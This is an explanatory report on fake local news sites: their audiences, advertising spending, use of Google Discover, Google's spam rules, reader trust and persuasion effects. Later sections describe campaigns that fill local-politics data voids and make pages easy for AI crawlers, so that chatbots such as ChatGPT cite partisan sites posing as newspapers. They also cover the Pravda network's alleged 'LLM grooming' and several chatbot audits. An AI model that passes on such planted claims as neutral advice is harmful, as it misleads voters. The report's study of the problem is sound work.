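The number of sites in a network had little to do with how often people shared them. The 11 sites of the Star network, a conservative chain that includes The Ohio Star and The Tennessee Star, accounted for about half of the group posts (21,878). Metric Media and its sister brands had more than 500 sites in the data but accounted for 5,409 posts.

Metric Media also stopped relying on free promotion. Facebook pages linked to its sites 392,849 times in 2020, 213,249 times in 2022, and only 4,735 times in the first eight months of 2024. The template networks were still publishing at least 1,000 articles a day for most of 2023, so they had not run out of articles to promote. Lepird and colleagues think the company decided to pay for advertising instead, and its ad spending rose from about $209,000 in 2020 to $977,000 in 2024.

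The advertising totals for Metric Media, Courier and the American Independent, the three organizations found to have advertised, show how much it cost to reach readers. An impression is one display of an advertisement, so one person can account for many impressions.

| Election year | Spending on Facebook ads | Impressions | Cost per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.1 million | 106 million | $11 |
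| 2022 | $0.7 million | 44 million | $17 |
| 2024 | $8.0 million | 328 million | $24 |

Courier accounted for 87% of the 2024 spending. The totals also leave out some operators, and NewsGuard's estimate for 2022 was about five times as high. With those caveats, the price of showing a voter a story more than doubled over the same four years that the price of writing one fell sharply. Some of the increase may come from competition to reach the same few people in swing states. Spending was significantly correlated with only one of the eight state characteristics tested, the closeness of the 2020 presidential vote. The other seven included economic output, education and rural population.

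Sites that bought more advertising also appeared more often in Facebook groups. The researchers take this as a sign that paid promotion increases organic sharing. But the correlation is weak, with spending accounting for about a third of the variation (R² = 0.35), and operators may have promoted the sites that people already liked.

Counts of Twitter posts are even less useful as a measure of readership. *Analysis and Detection of "Pink Slime" Websites in Social Media Posts* (Aljebreen, Meng and Dragut, 2024) collected 348,000 posts from January 2016 to May 2023 that linked to pink slime outlets. Posting surged between May and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Arizona Business Daily, Ohio Business Daily and Chicago City Wire caused most of the surge, and their own accounts wrote between 80% and almost 100% of the posts.

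Many posts in the collection consisted of a sentence copied from the article and cut off partway through, although Twitter's length limit didn't require it. Aljebreen and colleagues infer that bots wrote these posts. Without reading the articles, the researchers could tell pink slime posts from posts linking to other news with 92.5% accuracy, and the length and timing of a post helped more than its replies and reposts. The number of links to these sites on Twitter in the summer of 2022 is a poor measure of their popularity, because it mostly reflects how often three operators ran a script.

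### Visits since ChatGPT

No published study has repeated the 2020 measurement of fake local news sites. The closest study is *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which combined surveys with records of about six million website visits by 1,069 American adults. It found that AI-generated untrustworthy sites reached more people than before but made up a small fraction of visits to untrustworthy sites. Older adults and Republicans were still more likely to visit untrustworthy sites in general, but visits to the AI-generated ones showed no pronounced demographic pattern.

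Dahlke presented results from browsing panels in 2020 and 2024 at a conference in June 2026. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026) gives the main figures from his talk, along with the earlier figure for 2016.

| Election | Share of adults who visited an untrustworthy site |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 44% |
| 2020 | 26% |
| 2024 | About 16% |

The panels covered computers and phones from four weeks before each election to one week after. Facebook referred 16% of visits to untrustworthy sites in 2016, but only 3% by the later elections. Fewer people visited these sites in 2024 than before, but those who did visited more often.

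These percentages exclude AI-generated sites, which Dahlke checked against a separate list. Visits to these sites were few in both 2020 and 2024, but they increased. The increase is not very informative because hardly any site can have been AI-generated in 2020. Visits that year were presumably to sites that switched to AI later, and almost any use of the new sites would have produced an increase.

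Most Americans wrongly think that a larger share of the public visited untrustworthy sites in 2024 than in 2020. In Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* (2025), a survey of 1,000 people, 56% thought so, and only 8% thought the share had fallen.

These panels found no mass audience for fake news sites by the 2024 election, and they should have detected one if cheap text had created it. They are much weaker evidence about fake local news. Their lists weren't limited to local titles, and their data end before Prism existed and before NewsGuard's list of AI content farms nearly tripled. A national panel is also too small to measure the audience of a site that serves one town. A county of 100,000 people has about 0.03% of the country's population, so a panel of 1,069 adults would include about 0.3 of its residents on average, and could miss a fake newspaper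 that half the county read every day.

The only audience figures for individual networks come from their operators, who have reasons to exaggerate, yet the figures are mostly low. Many of Prism's titles had virtually no readers, and Drew Chapin's sites averaged about 2,600 visitors each. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text in general has grown mostly on sites that few others link to. Such sites are hard to come across.

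The Daily News Now!, a network of at least 433 AI-generated podcasts with names like Durham News Today, claims to reach "millions of listeners monthly". Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, could not verify this, but found that the network had released more than 350,000 episodes in about a month. If three million people had each listened to one of those episodes, the average episode would have had fewer than nine listeners.

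### Google Discover and other feeds

A new site has no regular readers, so it depends on a search engine or a feed to send it some. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* found that people who reach unreliable sites through a search engine were mostly looking for those particular sites. Search is therefore less help to a new site, because few people know its name. This is another reason to revive a title like the Ashland Daily Tidings, since people do search by name for a newspaper they have read for years.

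Google Discover, an automated feed on Android phones and in Google's apps, recommends articles without users having to search. It chooses them based on each user's past searches and activity. Reach, a large British newspaper publisher, called Discover its biggest source of referrals in late 2024.

In 2025 Malcolm Coles, a consultant who helps publishers find readers, found many fakes among the top-ranking stories on Google Discover in Britain, according to the journalism trade publication Press Gazette. Fake stories had tens of millions of views in one week that October, and many came from publishers that had appeared suddenly. One invented story about new driving licence rules for people over 62 had more than 40 million views. Eidosmedia, a company that sells publishing software, repeats Press Gazette's figures.

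These are by far the largest numbers for any site of this kind. Britain has fewer than 70 million people, so the 40 million views are almost certainly the number of times the headline appeared on a screen, and far fewer people must have opened the article. Coles got his data from commercial tools that track Discover rankings and have to estimate views. Still, if only one view in a hundred led to a click, the story had 400,000 readers, about nine times as many as Chapin reported for all his sites together.

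Operators have learned how to get their articles into the Discover feed. Jean-Marc Manach, the French journalist who collects AI-generated news sites, told Press Gazette that they look for trending subjects, generate several articles on each with large pictures and clickbait titles, and hope that one takes off. Some also provide what they call the "spark" by posting the link in Facebook groups or buying fake clicks, so that Discover's algorithm detects early interest and shows the story to more people. Most of the AI-generated articles fail, so a cost of one cent per article matters, because a human writer would have to be paid for the failures too.

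PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes the same method being used for fraud. An operation called Pushpaganda used AI-generated articles in Discover to persuade people to allow browser notifications, then sent them fake legal threats and scams. Researchers at HUMAN Security, a company that investigates advertising fraud, counted 240 million bid requests from Pushpaganda's sites in one week. A bid request is an automated offer to sell one advertising slot. If each page had 15 slots, like the worst page NewsGuard found in 2023, that would be at most 16 million page views, since the sites may have offered each slot to several buyers.

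None of these successes depended on posing as a town's newspaper. A story about driving licences can interest a whole country, while one about a school board can interest a few thousand people at most, so an operator who can get into Discover earns more from national clickbait. The growth of feeds may therefore have drawn commercial operators away from fake local news.

Apps built around local news are the exception. Reuters reported in June 2024 on NewsBreak, an app with more than 50 million monthly users that selects stories by location. On Christmas Eve 2023 it carried an AI-written story about a fatal shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey. The local police said no such shooting had happened, and the app removed the story four days after it appeared. It is unknown how many Bridgeton residents read it. An app like this can show a fake local story to people who live in the area, much as Discover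 can show a fake national story to readers across the country.

### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

404 Media found in January 2024 that Google News was promoting sites that used AI to copy other outlets' articles. Google replied that it tries to keep spam out but does not focus on whether a person or a machine wrote an article.

Two months later Google announced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to rank in search results rather than to help readers. The rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages, so light human editing doesn't exempt an operator. A companion rule covers expired web addresses that someone buys and refills with low-value material to exploit the old site's reputation, a description that closely fits revived newspaper titles. In April 2024 Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal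 content in search results by 45%, but it didn't publish data that would let anyone check the figure.

The best-documented case of Google applying its rule against scaled content abuse to fake local news came in 2026. National Today had a section of local stories from across the United States, with invented reporters and articles rewritten from real newspapers. *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished* (Bernstein, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the news site Futurism and an analysis by Glenn Gabe, a search consultant. Google had indexed more than 850,000 web addresses in the section. Shortly after Futurism published its article, Google penalized the section under the rule and removed it from search results.

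Bernstein runs a search marketing firm, and his figure of 850,000 addresses may be too high as a count of stories. Futurism's reporter gave up counting one day's articles at about 300. At that rate, 850,000 articles would have taken nearly eight years, so either daily output was many times higher or the addresses included lists and duplicates. Even a quarter of the total would roughly equal the 217,000 unique articles that Royal and Napoli recorded on Metric Media's and related sites in 78 days.

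The penalty seems to have worked, but it came only after a national publication had investigated the site. It was a manual action, meaning that a Google employee reviewed the site, and Gabe says that most enforcement is through manual actions. Before the penalty, Google's systems had indexed hundreds of thousands of the site's pages without stopping, and the operator had probably had plenty of time to earn back the site's costs.

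Other evidence suggests that the rule deters few people. The fake stories in Discover appeared a year and a half after it took effect. Manach's list more than tripled between July 2025 and mid-2026. In November 2026 Gabe reported that Google had indexed over six million pages of Facebook Answers, a directory of AI-generated summaries of public Facebook posts, and that they were appearing for millions of searches. This shows that an enormous set of machine-written pages can still rank, although Facebook Answers isn't a news site. Things might have been worse without the rule, but nobody outside Google has the data to tell.

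### Whether readers trust the sites

Kevin DeLuca's experiment at Yale tested whether people prefer real local news sites to algorithmic ones. Participants viewed both types of site, and some first received a tip sheet on how to judge a source, for example by checking bylines and looking for information about who runs the site. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*, 46% of participants without the tip sheet preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41% of those who had it. Participants who had the tip sheet used its advice, but it did not change the choice for most of them.

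Readers as a group only slightly favored real journalism, since 46% picked the algorithmic site and 50% would have done so by choosing at random. The effect of the tip sheet is harder to judge because the magazine doesn't give the number of participants. If each person made one choice, a difference of five percentage points would be statistically significant only with at least about 750 people in each group.

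The magazine describes the sites as largely AI-generated, but the ones it names, Detroit City Wire and North Boston News, belong to the template networks. So almost half of the participants preferred sites of a kind that hardly anyone visits in practice. These findings are compatible because the experiment showed people the sites, while the operators have difficulty attracting visitors.

Readers may also prefer a site without trusting it. The magazine suggests that people may like a site because it is convenient, agrees with them, or has fewer intrusive advertisements than a real newspaper. The last reason applies to sites with political clients, but not to AI content farms that depend on advertising.

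A Tow Center study looked at trust more directly by asking people to read an assigned site from the Metric Media network over time. Their final impressions of the sites were overwhelmingly negative, Columbia Journalism Review reported. A much smaller majority rated the sites as untrustworthy, and a very narrow majority thought the coverage was fair and balanced. Only about a dozen participants noticed a conservative bias at the beginning, but by the end about a third said their site had one.

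Readers could tell that the sites were bad well before they could tell that the sites were partisan. Center for Health Journalism's *As local news recedes, the rising tide of ‘pink slime’* adds that readers in the Tow Center's research were willing to take a site's claims of objectivity at face value. Real visitors mostly open a few articles and leave, so they have even less chance to notice a slant than the research participants had. Repeated exposure can help readers recognize a fake. Linda Pieczynski, who lives in a Chicago suburb, recognized a fake newspaper in her mail because it resembled one she had received before the previous election, and she wrote to her real local paper to warn others.

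Readers disliked the quality of the articles most, and language models probably improve it while leaving the slant as hard to see as before. That would tend to raise trust. The closest test, the DC Weekly survey, found almost no change in credibility, but the articles that the AI versions replaced were already competently written. A more relevant experiment would compare a template site with an AI-written one about the same town, but nobody appears to have run it.

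### Whether the articles change opinions

The standard early experiment on machine-written propaganda is *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), by Josh Goldstein and colleagues. They started with six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, a sentence or two from each article and examples of the style, and had it write new articles making the same point. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 Americans on whether they agreed with the articles' main claims.

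| What participants had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| Original propaganda article | 47.4% |

GPT-3's unedited articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and the gap largely disappeared when a person improved the instructions or discarded the weakest articles. Later work, including the DC Weekly survey, has not changed these findings much, and newer models write better than GPT-3 did.

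The large effect in the table, about 20 percentage points, comes from reading any article at all. The difference between human and machine writing is small by comparison. Participants read a text making one claim and answered a question about it straight away. Most had probably never thought about the subject, and the survey didn't measure whether they still agreed a month later.

Messages tailored to the individual may be an exception. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* calls the evidence on AI and persuasion inconclusive, and contrasts DC Weekly's result with a study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive. The operators of a fake local news site usually know only which town a visitor is interested in, so they would struggle to use this technique.

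Field experiments have found much less. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes one that ran for several months around the 2020 election and cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% in the feeds of consenting users. This had no measurable effect on many outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance. Average users saw little of this content before the experiment, so removing most of it barely changed what they read. The result therefore can't rule out an effect on the small group who saw a great deal.

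At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Prism's 200 titles may have published that many articles in a day or two. The agency nevertheless reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, though researchers still disagree about whether it influenced anyone's vote.

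A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much fake local news sites changed opinion in 2020. Suppose that each of the 3.7% of adults who visited a site read an article making the same political claim, and that it persuaded them as much as GPT-3's articles persuaded Goldstein's participants. The share of all adults who agreed with the claim would have risen by 0.7 percentage points. The real effect must have been far smaller, because the visitors were divided among hundreds of sites on both political sides and read different stories, and some of them already agreed. Doubling the number of visitors would have doubled the effect, but better or cheaper writing would have increased it only slightly.

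## How AI assistants pass the sites' stories on to readers

Fake local news sites have always struggled to attract visitors, but an AI assistant (a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that may cite web pages in its answers) can pass on their claims to people who never visit them. In October 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about competitive congressional races, and 19 of the answers cited a network of sites, most of which posed as local news outlets. The network had a few hundred pages. At Journatic's rate of $4 a story, people could have written them all for less than $2,000, so the operator didn't need a cheaper way to produce them.

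### How an assistant finds its sources

An assistant can answer some questions from what its language model learned in training. For recent or obscure subjects, it usually searches the web first:

1. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. The assistant feeds text from some of those pages to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer based on that text and links to some of the pages.

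The companies keep the details of their ranking secret. But a page has to come up in the search before the model can use it, so much of what helps a site in ordinary search results should also help it get into an assistant's answers.

A new site does best in what researchers call a data void, a subject with few reliable pages. Suppose an assistant reads ten pages for each question. If 5,000 pages discuss a presidential candidate's tax plan, a new site has to outrank nearly all of them to be read. If only six pages mention what a council candidate thinks about housing, the assistant will read the new site wherever it ranks.

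Local politics has many data voids, topics with little reliable information online, partly because so many newspapers have closed. Many of the remaining reliable sites also ask AI chatbots not to use their pages. NewsGuard reported in 2024 that 67% of top news sites do this. Publishers have good reasons, as Peter Schorsch found when AI bots overwhelmed Florida Politics, but this leaves chatbots with fewer alternatives to sites whose owners want chatbots to copy them.

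### The Kalamazoo Beacon and NPR's test

The security firm VisionHeight described the network in mid-October 2026. Its first report listed 37 sites in six states, and the firm soon raised its count to at least 14 states and 460 pages, according to Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*. The sites had names like Peach State Bulletin, cited one another, and explicitly allowed the big AI companies to copy their pages. They repeated hundreds of times that a candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about a particular issue, changing the issue each time.

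*Bot Mutiny* adds that many articles were written as questions and answers. Every site also had an llms.txt file, which most websites lack. This is a plain-text list of the site's articles for language models to read. It is unclear whether any of this helped, because nobody has compared these sites with similar ones that lacked such features. Other operators have tried the same approach. Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes an operation whose content appeared through 437 links on sites that reinforced each other, so that one source looked like many. The operation let AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages) take unlimited text from 98% of the pages that investigators checked.

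Ten of the 37 sites posed as local news outlets, and each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claimed to report on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's 4th district. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, the answer put McCann first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Beacon.

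That may have been accurate, since a site devoted to McCann would publish more about his plan than other outlets published about any other candidate's. The answer misled readers mainly by presenting an advertisement as a comparison of the candidates.

Older fake newspapers put more effort into looking real than the Beacon did. *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (Axios, 2022) described at least 51 sites that surrounded articles favoring Democrats with local headlines, sports and tourist attractions. The Beacon had no such filler, presumably because its operator didn't expect many people to browse it.

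NPR ran its questions on October 22 and 23.

| Service | Result for the 37 questions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19 answers cited the network |
| Gemini | No answer cited it; Gemini declined to answer seven questions |
| Google search, first page | No links to the network |
| Google's AI Overview | No mention of the network |

Of the 19 ChatGPT answers, 17 cited a site posing as a local outlet and two cited the network's state-level sites. NPR also found that ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report for all five Michigan city council candidates that the site covered. Five candidates is a small sample, but data voids are probably most common in races like these.

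NPR asked each question only once, though a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. With 37 answers, sampling error alone gives the rate a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 67%. The rate for congressional races in general would probably be much lower, because only ten of the 435 House districts had a site like the Beacon.

The batches of articles that made VisionHeight suspect AI could also have come from a template. A template could easily produce sentences that differ only in the candidate and issue, and the older template networks published about 460 articles every hour and a half.

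The sites' operator is unknown, but most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots but that pretending to be a news outlet is deceptive. Political strategists already openly discuss writing for chatbots without posing as news outlets. In *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, Robinson warns fellow campaigners that if their side hasn't published a clear, searchable answer to a question, AI systems will build one from whatever else exists.

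Republicans used fake local news sites in 2026 too. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six that One Nation ran in states with important Senate races. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI assistants cited these sites.

### How Google and OpenAI responded

The clean results for Google and Gemini may be due more to a recent cleanup of Google's search results than to Gemini being better at spotting fake sites. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, an established reference site on American elections. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation in that case and taken "swift action". It also said that its AI features are built on its search ranking systems, so removing a site from search would presumably also keep it out of Gemini's answers.

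OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgements, and that the company acts to improve answers when someone points out a problem. It isn't clear what OpenAI changed in this case. After OpenAI replied, NPR ran one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time. If ChatGPT cited the site in less than about 55% of answers to that query, the chance of five citations in five runs would be below 5%. Some of the new answers no longer credited McCann with the most detailed plan.

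The network affected Perplexity, an AI search service, as well as ChatGPT. VisionHeight told Johnson that Perplexity had cited the network's Tarheel State Report as its first source for an answer.

If OpenAI had blocked all 37 addresses, the operator could have replaced them for about $370, but replacements take time to appear in search results. The sites were about five weeks old when NPR ran its test. If OpenAI had blocked them when NPR published its story on October 30, the operator would have had four days to get new ones into ChatGPT's answers before the election. A quick block can therefore work well against this kind of campaign if somebody finds the sites in time.

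### Whether Russia has "groomed" the models

ChatGPT almost certainly found the Beacon by searching, because the site was too new to be in the model's training data. Some researchers also worry about a slower method called LLM grooming, in which propagandists publish so much material that AI companies train their models on it.

The usual example is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which helped spread the "exclusive" in Silver City News. According to Andreyeva in *Taming the Machines*, a company in Crimea runs it. Its sites mostly republish Russian media and blogs in many languages, and they have almost no real readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in a year, compared with an average of about 2.8 million for the American template networks.

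NewsGuard had already tested chatbots on fake local news in June 2024. It gave each of ten chatbots 57 prompts based on 19 false stories linked to John Mark Dougan's 167 sites, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. About a third of the answers repeated the false claims, and some cited the fake local sites as authorities. Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) notes that this happened even with neutral questions. It suggests that names such as The Arizona Observer and The Houston Post, which sound like old newspapers, misled the chatbots. That is plausible, but a data void would also explain the results, because few reliable outlets cover a newly invented story.

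In March 2025, NewsGuard ran a similar audit of ten chatbots using claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers, and 56 of 450 answers linked to Pravda sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. That April, they ran their own test from Manchester and Bern, asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

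| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| About details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| About widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The chatbots cited the Pravda network's sites only where better pages were scarce. If the network had corrupted the models in training, its sites should have turned up across all types of question. Nearly all of the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers that cited the network used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

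The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so the sample is smaller than it looks. But *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also found little sign of the Pravda network. It tested four chatbots with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine and found only two links to Pravda sites. The chatbots cited other sources tied to the Russian state in 18% of answers, and how often they did so depended on the wording of the question.

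| Wording | Share of answers citing Russian state-linked sources |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% |
| Biased toward Russia's view | 18% |
| Demanding evidence for a pro-Russian claim | 24% |

Leading questions therefore explain part of the problem, but answers to about one in nine neutral questions also cited such a source. An answer can cite a source without presenting its claims as true.

These replies are good evidence against the idea that Russia has already corrupted the models through their training data, but much weaker evidence that the assistants are safe when they search the web. An operator can look for a data void and fill it deliberately, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some voids artificially. They conclude that users are unlikely to see Kremlin disinformation under normal conditions, because it takes a very specific question about a poorly covered subject.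 Such questions are normal in local politics, where a voter might ask what a council candidate thinks about housing, even if they are rare for a subject like biological laboratories in Armenia, one of those in the study. Nor do the questions have to be partisan, since NPR's question about affordability didn't favor either party.

Some false stories reach assistants even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that stories from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread through so many outlets that they eventually turn up in search results. A gap in reliable coverage can also close. In November 2025, Andreyeva asked four chatbots about a Pravda network story claiming that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Zelensky. Perplexity presented the story as true, while Gemini described it as unverified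 and probably part of an information operation. A week later, Perplexity described it as an unverified rumor.

### Audits from 2026

Newer audits show that assistants still repeat planted claims. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August 2025, the figure was more than a third. That may be a slight improvement, but with only ten claims, the difference could easily reflect which ones NewsGuard chose.

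Anthropic's Claude did worse on pro-Kremlin falsehoods than in earlier audits. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, asked it about such falsehoods as a typical user might. Claude repeated them 15% of the time, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time it did. In seven audits between March 2025 and February 2026, it had cited such media 4% of the time. In one example from Ynetnews' *Claude increasingly trips over Russian, Iranian propaganda, report says*, Claude wrongly confirmed that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the Tisza River, and cited Pravda and RT. More frequent web searches by Claude could explain the change, but the cause isn't known.

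Another NewsGuard audit in 2026 found that leading chatbots repeated pro-China false claims more often when asked in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%). NewsGuard attributes the difference to the dominance of Chinese state-sponsored content in Mandarin, where an assistant has fewer independent pages to draw on.

NewsGuard asks chatbots about claims it knows to be false, so its percentages don't apply to ordinary questions. It also licenses its ratings to AI companies, which gives it a commercial reason to show that chatbots need better sources. But Marchl and colleagues used typical questions, which addresses one of the main academic objections to the earlier audits.

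### Is an answer worse than a search result?

People were manipulating search results long before AI assistants existed. The South Florida Standard tried to rank high in searches, and one of VisionHeight's sites reached Google's first page without a chatbot's help. Patrick Warren, who studies online deception at Clemson University, told NPR that disguised advertising has a long history.

Still, an assistant changes what the reader sees. Search results list the Kalamazoo Beacon beside its competitors, and a voter who clicks on it would soon notice that every story is about McCann. ChatGPT ranked the candidates itself and showed the Beacon only as a link. The recommendation appeared to come from an assistant that has no obvious stake in the race and that the voter may already use for work or homework.

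Search engines were already partly doing this. For years before ChatGPT, Google placed a short extract from one page above its other results for some questions. Those extracts repeated a site's own words and named the site, whereas an assistant can combine several sources into a judgement that none of them published, even for a question the operator never anticipated.

Voters could already read hidden advertising that looked like local news before language models, so that is not a new harm. But a campaign could not previously buy personal recommendations from a seemingly neutral adviser to anyone who asked. The nearest substitute was to pay many people to pose as neutral neighbors and answer questions, which would have cost far more than 37 websites. The assistant's recommendation is therefore a better candidate for a new harm than any change language models have made to how the articles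 are written, though it only counts as one if voters receive and use such recommendations.

### What nobody has measured

There is no public count of how many people asked an assistant about these races. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults, but that figure includes people who searched for any kind of information.

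A House district has about 600,000 adults, so around 126,000 of them would use a chatbot to find information. If one in 100 of those asks about the House race, half the answers cite a fake local site, and one in 20 people who get such an answer changes their vote, then about 630 people would get the answer and about 32 would change their vote. These three rates are invented, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. About 32 votes would matter only in an extremely close House race, but a city council race with a few thousand voters could be decided by fewer.

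King's College London describes experiments in which chatbots changed the political opinions of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The amount of information the chatbots gave accounted for 44% of the persuasive effect, and adding plausible claims made them more persuasive even when accuracy fell. But researchers had designed those chatbots to persuade. An answer that lists several candidates and puts one of them first would probably have a smaller effect, and nobody has tested how answers like the one about McCann affect voters.

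It is also hard to tell errors caused by planted articles from the assistants' other mistakes. Robinson cites a study by Demos, a British think tank, in which chatbots gave misinformation in response to about a third of the questions tested before Scotland's 2026 election, including invented candidates and wrong election dates. A wrong date from a chatbot could cause a voter to miss the election even if no fake newspaper was involved.

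OpenAI and Google could answer some of these questions from their own records. They could count how often their assistants linked to one of the 37 sites and how often users clicked those links, without publishing anyone's conversations. Alyukov and colleagues have called for AI companies to release combined data on how people use chatbots, which would show whether ordinary voters ask the kind of question NPR asked.

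## What forecasters expected and what happened

Forecasters correctly expected language models to make fake news cheap, plentiful and varied. Their predictions about readers have been less accurate so far than those of sceptics, who expected little change in what people see and believe, though nobody has measured some of the disputed outcomes.

### Warnings from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the company withheld the larger ones "due to concerns about the potential for misuse", including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

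OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 nine months later, after finding "minimal evidence of misuse so far". Its researchers had watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation, where they saw people discuss misusing the model but nobody writing code to do it. They concluded that unskilled users and small developers were a less immediate danger than they had thought, but said they could not see what governments were doing. They also warned that an easy public tool for producing text in bulk would let unskilled people misuse the model, and that they couldn't predict when one would appear.

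ChatGPT became that tool three years later. The operators reporters have since identified mostly resemble the small developers OpenAI had in mind, people with some programming skill who could build a product. Two examples are Matthew Henderson of Good Daily and Huzafa Nawaz, who sold automated news sites for $80.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, were more certain. They wrote of the "inevitability" of AI-generated fake news and expected propagandists to produce "realistic-looking propaganda at scale". They built a model called Grover, which could write a whole article from a headline and then invent an author for it. Paid raters judged real news, Grover's ordinary news, articles from propaganda sites and Grover's rewrites of those articles, with 100 articles of each type and three raters per article. Grover's ordinary news scored below real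 news, but its rewrites of propaganda scored higher than the originals, with average trustworthiness rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the 2019 paper that introduced the article-writing model Grover, was hopeful about detection. After training on 5,000 of Grover's articles, a version of Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detector. However, that version was an earlier copy of the model that had written the articles, and investigators rarely have a copy of the model behind the articles they are checking.

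Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), a team from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, made the most detailed predictions in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They expected a "larger number and more diverse group of propagandists", more work for firms that sell propaganda, bigger campaigns, more persuasive messages and new tactics such as personal chatbots. They also expected propaganda to become "less discoverable", because investigators often found campaigns by searching for copied text.

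Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident only that language models would be useful to propagandists, and said the exact use was unclear. They listed the arrival of a free, easy-to-use tool for writing text as an important unknown. ChatGPT had been released several weeks before they published in January 2023.

### The sceptics

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that fears about the quantity, quality and personalization of AI misinformation were "overblown". They reasoned that better writing may not help a propagandist, because polished text can seem less authentic. They also noted that a language model doesn't improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person. Personalized messages have had limited effects on most people, who don't pay attention to them, according to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about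 the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*.

The argument about delivery applies well to fake local news, because a site's operator can use a model to write a different article for every reader in town but still has to get those readers to open the page.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2024 elections, examined cases from Wired's database of AI use in elections around the world. Half involved no deception, according to a passage that Schneier quotes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for instance if made by a hired video editor or voice actor. Reason reports that no estimate exceeded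 a few hundred dollars. They concluded that people should focus more on the demand for misinformation than on its supply.

The forecasters' cost estimate is convincing for a single fake video, since any campaign can afford a few hundred dollars. It is less relevant to small advertising sites, most of which could not have afforded even Journatic's $4 a story.

Bruce Schneier, a public policy lecturer at Harvard, pointed out in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that two of the main false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign also spread without AI's help. One was that immigrants were eating pets, and the other concerned the government's response to two hurricanes.

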